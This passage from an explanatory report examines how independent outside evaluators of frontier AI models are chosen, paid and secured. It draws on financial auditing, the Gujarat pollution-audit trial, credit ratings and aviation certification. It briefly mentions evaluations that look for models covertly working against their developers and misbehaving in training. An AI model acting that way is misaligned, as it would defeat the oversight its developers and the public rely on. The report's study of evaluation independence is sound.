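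The incident in May came closer to what developers fear. Someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might want access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a flaw in its public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in the viewer's database. METR took the viewer offline as a precaution, then restored it without noticing the flaw, which an independent security researcher later found and reported. The hackers had probed the viewer, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

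METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and a security firm it hired confirmed its findings on the first. The incidents partly support the developers' objection, since evaluators attract attackers and make ordinary mistakes, and a security certificate doesn't prevent them. They also show why separating sensitive material helps, since the stolen key gave access only to what the public could already buy. That separation had partly failed in May. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications onto separate infrastructure.

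### Ways to make access safer

The simplest way to protect the weights is to keep the model on the developer's servers and give evaluators an API that returns activations or runs fine-tuning jobs. For more sensitive work, evaluators can read documents in a secure room at the developer's offices, without taking copies.

Some privacy-preserving tools aim to reduce how much developers and evaluators have to trust each other. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run the evaluator's private test on the developer's private model and release only the agreed result. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a claim about a model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that these tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online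 at once.

Other remedies are ordinary office controls. One is separation of duties, which means no single person can do everything needed to extract sensitive material. For example, one person might approve access while another runs the test. Another is to give evaluators only the access their task requires, through accounts that expire automatically. Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators apply a similar principle to whole organisations.

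All this takes staff time, especially at the developer. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control on their list to the developer, and most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so the two sides don't have to negotiate new ones each time. That should help with paperwork, but staff still have to build and maintain the secure systems.

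Both faults behind METR's incidents were in systems that METR's side had set up, so leaving the technical controls to developers would not have prevented the incidents. A spending limit from the developer would have reduced the loss in March. But METR itself had to find the May flaw, so evaluators that want deeper access will need to pay for more security staff of their own.

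## Independence rules in financial auditing and whether they work

Deep access to a model is of little use if the evaluator keeps quiet about what it finds. Financial auditors have long had access to companies' books, so debate about their independence has mostly been about who chooses them, who pays them and what else they hope to earn from the client.

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required American companies with publicly traded shares to file financial reports and have outside auditors check them. The auditor states whether the reports follow generally accepted accounting principles, the profession's common rules. Investors and lenders rely on this opinion, but the audited company pays for it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) points out that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report,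 which gives an auditor a reason not to write one. Some auditors also bid low for a first contract, hoping to earn more from the client later.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after cutting its reported profits by about $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen earned millions from this work and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Other large accounting firms had similar incentives. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits.

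In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed banning auditors from selling several of these services to their audit clients. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC a letter, written by Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit, saying that Andersen's double role was valuable to investors. The accounting firms lobbied hard against the proposal, and the SEC settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

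Andersen also had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron.

Consulting fees gave Andersen more to lose by displeasing Enron. This does not prove that they caused the bad audit, because Andersen could also have lost its audit fees. Researchers disagree about whether high consulting fees generally bias auditors.

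### The American rules after 2002

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running the client's internal audit. An auditor that designs a client's accounting system later has to check its own work, and large consulting fees give it a reason to avoid conflict with the client. The ban did not cover tax services, and the Act allowed exemptions case by case.

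The Act also made the audit committee, a group of independent directors on the client's board, responsible for hiring the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work. This makes it harder for executives to dismiss an auditor who questions their figures. But the company still pays the auditor, and its directors may also prefer a favorable audit.

A partner who has worked with the same executives for years may come to trust them too much or be reluctant to reverse his or her own decisions. The Act therefore requires the lead partner to hand the audit to another partner after five years. The new partner works for the same firm, however, and that firm still wants to keep the client. Three former SEC chairmen supported rotating the whole firm, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

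An auditor who hopes for a job with the client also has a reason to be lenient. The Act's cooling-off rule bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Moore and colleagues consider the Act's limits on such moves far too weak, because auditors at all levels often take jobs with clients.

The ban on financial interests is older than the Act. An auditor who owns shares in a client gains if a favourable opinion raises the share price. Before the Act, Bazerman and Lowenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, told the SEC that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. The rule against this was unambiguous, but few partners sold the forbidden shares, even though they knew in advance that regulators would examine their investments.

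Investors cannot see whether an audit was careful, so the Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. The board sets auditing standards and can investigate and punish firms. In the 1980s the profession had responded to criticism largely by forming new committees and expanding peer review, in which accounting firms check one another. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a body like the board for AI, an "auditor of auditors".

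### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact if the client's interests don't affect its judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that they do. In 2000 the SEC adopted a test of appearance, which an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not be impartial.

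Apparent independence is easier to enforce than actual independence, because regulators can observe an auditor's shareholdings and contracts but not its state of mind. But an auditor can appear independent and still favour the client. Moore and colleagues argue that the 2002 reforms improved the appearance of independence more than independence itself, because they left the basic relationship between client and firm in place. If they are right, the reforms could do harm by making investors trust clean opinions more without making those opinions more reliable.

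Disclosure has a similar weakness. Experiments that Moore and colleagues cite suggest that advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Recipients also find it hard to discount the advice, even when they know about the conflict and try to resist its influence.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of pollution rather than company accounts. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

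Plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports.

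Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore presumably skipping some measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 plants under a new system, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

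- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

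Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Comparison late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
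| Excess of readings within the limit in auditors' reports over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would show the plant as compliant without looking suspiciously good.

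The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms tended to report more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is consistent with the regulator's record of rarely threatening to close plants slightly over the limit but often threatening those far above it. The size of the effect is less certain, since a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part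 of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Because each plant in the new system got the whole package, the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings, and if plants chose their own auditors, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it gets them hired. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers had no randomised comparison group for it.

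Extra inspections of the plants had less effect. In a related part of the trial, the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections of some plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the funders, gives preliminary results showing that inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

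Like American financial auditing, the old Gujarat system had qualified auditors, a form of rotation and penalties for false reports, but the client still chose and paid the auditor. The new system changed who chose and paid the auditor, which most of the American rules do not do. American audits may still be more reliable than Gujarat's were, because large accounting firms have valuable reputations and face closer oversight. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

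### When issuers began to pay for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors. Its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

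While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the fee was probably larger or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the bond market would not easily explain this, since that should have raised Moody's ratings too.

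Higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same changes and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those paid by investors. It attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. Both studies may be right, because a closer relationship can give an agency better information while also making it more generous. An AI developer's contractor faces the same trade-off between access and candour.

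Charging investors for ratings also creates a conflict of interest, because investors care which way a rating goes. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that a client's position in a company can bias investor-paid ratings, though the bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors. By contrast, the auditor's pay in Gujarat came from a pool with no stake in whether a particular plant passed.

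### Moral seduction

Moore and colleagues argue that conflicts of interest corrupt audits far more often through unconscious bias than through bribes or deliberate fraud. In a process they call "moral seduction", pressures to favour the client build up gradually, and most professionals don't notice how far the pressures have shifted their conclusions.

One mechanism is selective attention, in which people look harder for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and criticize unwelcome evidence more. People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is a particular problem for auditors, whose main task is to accept or reject figures the client has already prepared. A reviewer who starts from an AI developer's risk report is in much the same position.

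Another mechanism is escalation. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year, the client goes slightly over the line, and the auditor accepts it because objecting would call the earlier decision into question. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they did, although neither set out to commit fraud.

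*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgements shifted towards the interests of a party they were associated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. The experiments support the idea of unconscious bias, but they don't measure how much occurs in real audits.

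The Gujarat trial is weak evidence for moral seduction. An auditor who invents a pollution reading presumably knows it, and the same firms became more accurate where their incentives changed. Moral seduction seems more likely when an auditor has to use judgement, such as estimating whether a customer will pay its debts, than when the auditor is reading an instrument. Ruling out an AI capability often requires judgement too.

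If much of the bias is unconscious, punishing dishonest auditors will not remove it. In the SEC's hearings in 2000, commissioners looked for an email or memo proving that consulting had corrupted an audit. An auditor who sincerely believed the client's figures would not have written one. Moore and colleagues therefore want to change auditors' incentives and have auditors assess a company's finances themselves instead of only approving the client's assessment.

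### Whether to rotate the whole firm

Replacing the whole audit firm every few years could interrupt escalation, because the new firm has no past decisions to defend. It also limits how much an auditor can lose by displeasing a client. In a hypothetical case, an audit earns a firm $10 million a year and the firm expects to keep the client for 20 years. An unwelcome opinion in the first year puts $190 million of later fees at risk. If the law requires a new firm every five years, only $40 million is at risk. If the client also cannot dismiss the auditor during those five years, none of those fees are at risk.

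Moore and colleagues recommend this last arrangement. They also want to bar everyone involved in an audit from taking a job with the client. But after a rotation, the new auditor doesn't know the business and may miss things that its predecessor would have caught.

The evidence on mandatory auditor rotation is mixed. Several studies that Moore and colleagues cite find that independence and audit quality decline the longer an auditor works for the same client. But some studies of rotation itself suggest that it improves audits, and others that it harms them. Gujarat's three-year limit clearly did not produce honest reports on its own. A plant could replace one lenient auditor with another, and the new auditor would still want to please its next client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

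An alternative is to let someone who would lose money from a bad audit choose the auditor. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal by Ronen under which companies would buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. The insurer would want to know about problems because it would have to pay the resulting claims. Investors could also judge from the price of the insurance how much the insurer trusted the accounts.

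### Why financial audit is the easier case

Financial auditors use detailed accounting principles that apply to many companies. The principles leave room for judgement, and the SEC has generally relied on the accounting industry to write them, but an individual client cannot change them to avoid failing. An AI developer, by contrast, usually sets its own capability thresholds and can change them. Even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are "nascent", according to Brundage and colleagues.

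Financial audit also has many competing firms, although four dominate the work for the largest companies. Competition doesn't always help, since Gujarat's auditors competed by selling cheap and favourable reports. But a central body can assign auditors at random only if enough of them can do the job. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. Few organisations can test whether a frontier AI model could help someone develop novel weapons, so a central body would often have few evaluators to choose from.

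Shareholders can also sue an auditor over a bad audit. Congress weakened this threat in 1995 by generally limiting each defendant's liability to its share of the blame. Moore and colleagues doubt that the distant risk of a lawsuit outweighs the immediate benefit of keeping a client happy. Still, the risk gives auditors a reason to be careful, and a lawsuit lets courts demand their records. No comparably established law covers what AI evaluators owe the people who rely on their results.

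Bad accounts also tend to be discovered eventually. Transactions leave invoices and bank records, and a company that invents profits may run out of cash. Waste Management, another Andersen client, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators later found that Andersen had helped hide this. A false negative in an AI evaluation may leave no such evidence, because a dangerous capability can go unused or unnoticed.

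Back-checks are harder to apply for the same reason. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same plant and expect to find roughly the true levels. With an AI model, a second team can rerun a test on a saved copy to check whether the first team reported its scores honestly. But if both teams use weak elicitation, both will get low scores, however capable the model is.

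## Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

A company that needs a financial audit chooses and pays its own auditor. AI developers also decide which outside evaluators may test their unreleased models, but they don't always pay those evaluators. Some evaluators rely on donations, others charge fees, and governments fund a few.

### Donations, fees and public money

METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. The donors it names include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million (CNBC 2026).

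METR can operate on that income without developers' money, but it still needs access to their models. Developers also give METR free credits to use the models, and the theft from METR in March showed how valuable such credits can be. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR has acknowledged that free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship" with AI companies.

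AVERI, the auditing institute, has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and it took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better mechanism. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a good result or rewarding Apollo Research through some other channel, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

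Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds tests of how well models perform tasks from particular industries. CNBC reports that it announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. A firm like this has to satisfy investors who expect growth, so losing a large client could hurt it by more than the lost fee.

The AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees, but its access to models is less secure. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, a Polish news report from autumn 2026, says that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on giving the institute American models. An evaluator that no developer pays can therefore still lose access if a foreign government objects.

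### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

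Anthropic said it paid evaluators directly because the work was important and urgent, but said funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". It also acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. The deal lasts three years, and the companies did not disclose its financial terms, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work mentioned the potential conflict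 of interest.

Arthur Andersen had a conflict of interest because Enron paid it for consulting, whereas Accenture has one because it hopes to earn money from other companies by helping them use Claude. If its evaluators publicly reported a serious problem with Claude, some of those customers might hesitate, and Accenture would lose business along with Anthropic. A three-year deal signed in December 2025 would also come up for renewal at an awkward time, in late 2028, a little before the middle of the five-year evaluation plan.

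Accenture's size gives it some protection. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to offend such a large customer, and Accenture could survive losing the evaluation contract, while a small evaluator with few other clients might not. But Faculty's staff would need to know that the rest of Accenture would support an unwelcome finding. Andersen's internal standards group had no such support when it objected to the Enron audit.

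On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. According to AFP, it asked that evaluating organisations, at a minimum:

- stay outside the ownership and control of the leading AI developers;
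- do no other substantial business with those developers;
- refuse any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and nothing published suggests that it fails the other two. The letter's minimum conditions would still let a developer pay its evaluator, so Apollo Research could keep charging fees. They also do not specify who chooses the evaluator. A flat fee formally meets the third condition, but if the developer decides whether to renew the contract, the evaluator may reasonably suspect that its next fee depends on its findings. The evaluators behind the letter also stood to benefit from it, since a ban on other commercial business would keep large consulting firms out of their market.

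### What the developer chooses

In November 2026 OpenAI announced its own embedded programme, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves the individual members of each team. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

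OpenAI did not obviously pick lenient evaluators. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident and publicly warned readers about OpenAI's control over what METR could publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of all four choices but objects to the questions they will answer. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, but nobody will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A developer that controls an evaluation's scope can hire a tough evaluator and still keep it from examining an awkward subject.

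Goodfire makes tools for examining the inside of models, and its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but a possible buyer at that price still has a kind of influence that does not appear in any evaluation contract.

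Developers may also limit whom else an evaluator can work for. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would protect trade secrets by stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the bar covered whole organisations, not just individual staff, it would also make them more dependent on the developer they work for. An organisation that upset its only client would lose all its fees, rather than the fifth it would lose if it had five equal clients.

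### Less visible ties

An evaluator that takes no payment can still have reasons to be lenient, such as hoping to be invited back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after giving an unfavourable report.

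Many people who can test advanced models learned how at the companies that build them. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, used to be OpenAI's policy chief (Fortune, 2026). A former employee may know where to look for problems but be reluctant to embarrass old colleagues. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company usually have to wait some time before they can sell their shares. An evaluator could then lose money by reporting that a former employer's model was dangerous. People who have never worked at the developer face a similar conflict if they might later get a job there.

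Apollo Research excludes people from evaluations of any organisation in which they have a financial interest. This seems right, but the published rule does not mention interests in rival organisations. Someone with shares in Anthropic might gain if OpenAI had to delay a model, and so have a reason to judge OpenAI's models too harshly. In an evaluation meant to rule out a dangerous capability, judging too harshly is less dangerous than judging too leniently, but it is still a bias, and a developer could fairly use it to dispute the result.

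Donors can also influence an evaluator. METR guards against the most obvious case by refusing donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but the rule on its website does not mention people who invest in those companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among the critics who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but it doesn't settle whether an investor in Anthropic could influence METR through a donation or a friendship.

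Some evaluators have social ties to AI developers, and much of what outsiders know about these ties comes from METR's own disclosures. METR works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some staff of AI developers. In one project, some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Moore and colleagues' account of unconscious bias in auditors applies easily to AI evaluators. An evaluator who eats lunch with a model's developers will hear their explanations for a worrying result more often, and more sympathetically, than a stranger would, but may also hear about problems that a stranger would miss.

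METR also has a non-financial tie to developers. It has advised them on their safety policies, many of which build on an approach METR prototyped, and it now reviews the risk reports Anthropic writes under such a policy. This resembles the self-review that American law tries to prevent among auditors. METR's conflict is milder because it gave advice while the developers wrote the policies, and in 2026 it criticised Anthropic's reasoning quite freely. But METR may find it easier to say that a developer applied a policy badly than that the whole approach was a mistake.

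Evaluators also have ties to one another. The AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders and partners, and both test OpenAI's models. Readers who treat their findings as fully independent will probably be a little too confident in conclusions the two share.

### AI evaluation against the audit rules

The table compares these arrangements with the main American rules for financial auditors.

| Audit rule | In AI evaluation | Evidence |
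|---|---|---|
| An auditor may not sell its client many other services | Partly met | METR sells developers nothing, though it has advised them on safety policies. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic. |
| Independent directors hire the auditor and set its pay | Not met | Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, Reuters reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but did not do so for the August 2026 edition. |
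| The lead partner hands over after five years | Not met | Apollo Research lists no rotation among its published norms. METR's published tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models go back only to 2023, so a five-year limit would not yet affect it. |
| A firm may not audit a company whose top executives recently worked on its audit | Not met | Cooling-off periods for evaluators are still a proposal, made by Brundage and colleagues among others. |
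| Auditors may hold no financial interest in a client | Partly met | Apollo Research excludes staff with an interest from the evaluation concerned. METR refuses donations from developers' employees. |
| The client discloses what it pays the auditor for each kind of service | Partly met | METR discloses that it uses models for free. The voluntary AEF-1 standard asks evaluators about conflicts of interest. The terms of Accenture's 2025 partnership are secret. |
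| A public board inspects auditors' work | Not met | Evaluators make their own disclosures under AEF-1. California passed a law to register AI auditors only in September 2026. |

The "partly met" verdict covers evaluators that differ widely. METR would satisfy most of the rules about money, and it exceeds them in one respect, because the developers it evaluates do not pay it, while even the strictest American rules let the client pay the auditor. The rules would bar Accenture from auditing a listed company with which it ran a joint business.

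A developer could put its independent directors in charge of hiring evaluators without waiting for a new law or institution. The directors would choose the evaluator, agree on the scope of the evaluation and receive the findings, and executives could not end the contract. The directors would still want the company to do well, but an evaluator that upset the staff preparing a release would no longer depend on those staff for its next contract.

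### Ways to change who chooses and pays

Anthropic's first suggestion, a pooled fund, would collect money from several developers and pay evaluators from the total. No single developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, but a developer could threaten to leave the pool. With five equal contributors, one departure would cut the budget by 20%. A pool also would not correct a bias that all its contributors share, such as a preference for tests that rarely delay a release. How well the fund worked would depend largely on who ran it.

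The amounts should not be an obstacle. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, nearly three times what donors committed to METR in the six months before its August announcement. But the industry lacks an organisation to hold the money and decide who gets it.

A levy would turn developers' contributions into something like a tax, so a developer could not withdraw in protest. The legislature would have to set the rate and could come under pressure to lower it, but that would be a slow and public way to punish an evaluator for one report. Funding evaluators from general taxation would remove developers' money entirely, but it would expose evaluators to budget cuts and to governments' own interests. A government that wants its national companies to lead in AI may not welcome a finding that slows them down. METR already receives some public money from Britain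 and the European Union, but it has many other donors, so neither could easily close it down.

All three of these remedies change who pays, but a developer could still pick the evaluator it liked best. If a third body assigned evaluators, developers would lose that choice. Researchers and others proposed something close to this in a 2024 open letter. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports that the letter asked companies to let independent reviewers judge researchers' applications for access to AI models, partly out of concern that companies would select their own evaluators. If the developer still paid an assigned evaluator directly, it could haggle over the fee or pay late. Assignment therefore works best together with a pool or a levy, as it did in Gujarat.

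Government licensing is a weaker version of the same idea. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license organisations to verify AI companies' safety. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. The risk of losing its licence gives an evaluator a reason to be careful. But licensed evaluators still have to compete for a developer's approval if the developer can choose among them, and that kind of competition led Gujarat's certified auditors to report false readings.

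Insurers might choose evaluators more strictly, because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie trace insurers' role in safety inspection to steam boilers. After an explosion at a German brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. An August 2026 article in Fortune predicted that the FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law on independent verification, would eventually draw insurers into AI as well.

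AI disasters are harder for insurers to handle than boiler explosions. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and insurers could usually afford to cover the damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An insurer with $20 billion to lose would bear at most 4% of the damage from a $500 billion disaster, so it would have much less reason than the public to prevent one. It might also accept a lenient evaluator to win the developer's business. Insurance would probably work better for frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems.

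None of these remedies gives an evaluator access to a model. Even a well-funded evaluator assigned by a neutral body can still fail if the developer offers it only four days and a version of the model that refuses to answer. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Whether strict rules would exclude the experts

The main objection to strict rules is that few people would be left to do the work. Freedman estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and so will probably have had professional contact with the companies. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the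 skills a project needs against the potential for bias.

Bloomfield's point is a strong argument against banning everyone who has ever worked for a developer, but a much weaker defence of other ties. Holding shares in the company under test does not make a tester more skilled, and Accenture's consulting business does not help Faculty find dangerous capabilities. Rules against those ties would add some expense and inconvenience. A ban on commercial ties would also exclude some large firms that can hire quickly, which matters if the work is as urgent as Anthropic believes.

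For personal ties, excluding people from particular evaluations loses less expertise than keeping them out of the field. Someone whose partner works at OpenAI could still test Anthropic's models, though they might be biased against a rival of their partner's employer. If a project needs a specialist who has a conflict, the evaluator could let that person design and run the tests while someone without the conflict interprets the results and signs the report. This would protect the interpretation better than the testing, because a specialist who unconsciously made less effort to elicit the model's capabilities would produce low scores that looked sound.

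## Delegated certification in aviation

American aviation has a similar shortage of independent experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner design, lets the manufacturer's employees make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. Under this arrangement, called delegated certification, the company that did the work employs the people who check it. American rules bar a listed company's employees from acting as its external auditor. Aviation still has an excellent safety record, but two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX exposed serious faults in delegated certification.

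### How an airliner gets its certificate

An airliner design needs a type certificate, which the FAA grants once it is satisfied that the design meets its airworthiness standards. The manufacturer first shows compliance through analysis, laboratory tests and test flights. Someone acting for the FAA then judges whether the evidence is good enough. The factory also needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate.

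A manufacturer that redesigns an existing model can apply to amend the old certificate, and then only the changed parts and whatever they affect need a new assessment. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the model's 12th derivative. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had followed the rule for changed designs, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many separate changes on the whole aircraft.

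The FAA delegates findings because it has neither the staff nor the detailed knowledge to make them all. Its office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's account of a 2021 audit. By 2024 Boeing had more than 1,000 people doing delegated work. In an earlier audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft (DOT OIG, 2015). A manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than an outsider could, and AI developers' similar knowledge of their own models is one of the arguments for letting them do the testing.

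In October 2019, after both MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers contributed to that record along with certification, so the record does not prove that delegation is safe.

### Organization Designation Authorization, step by step

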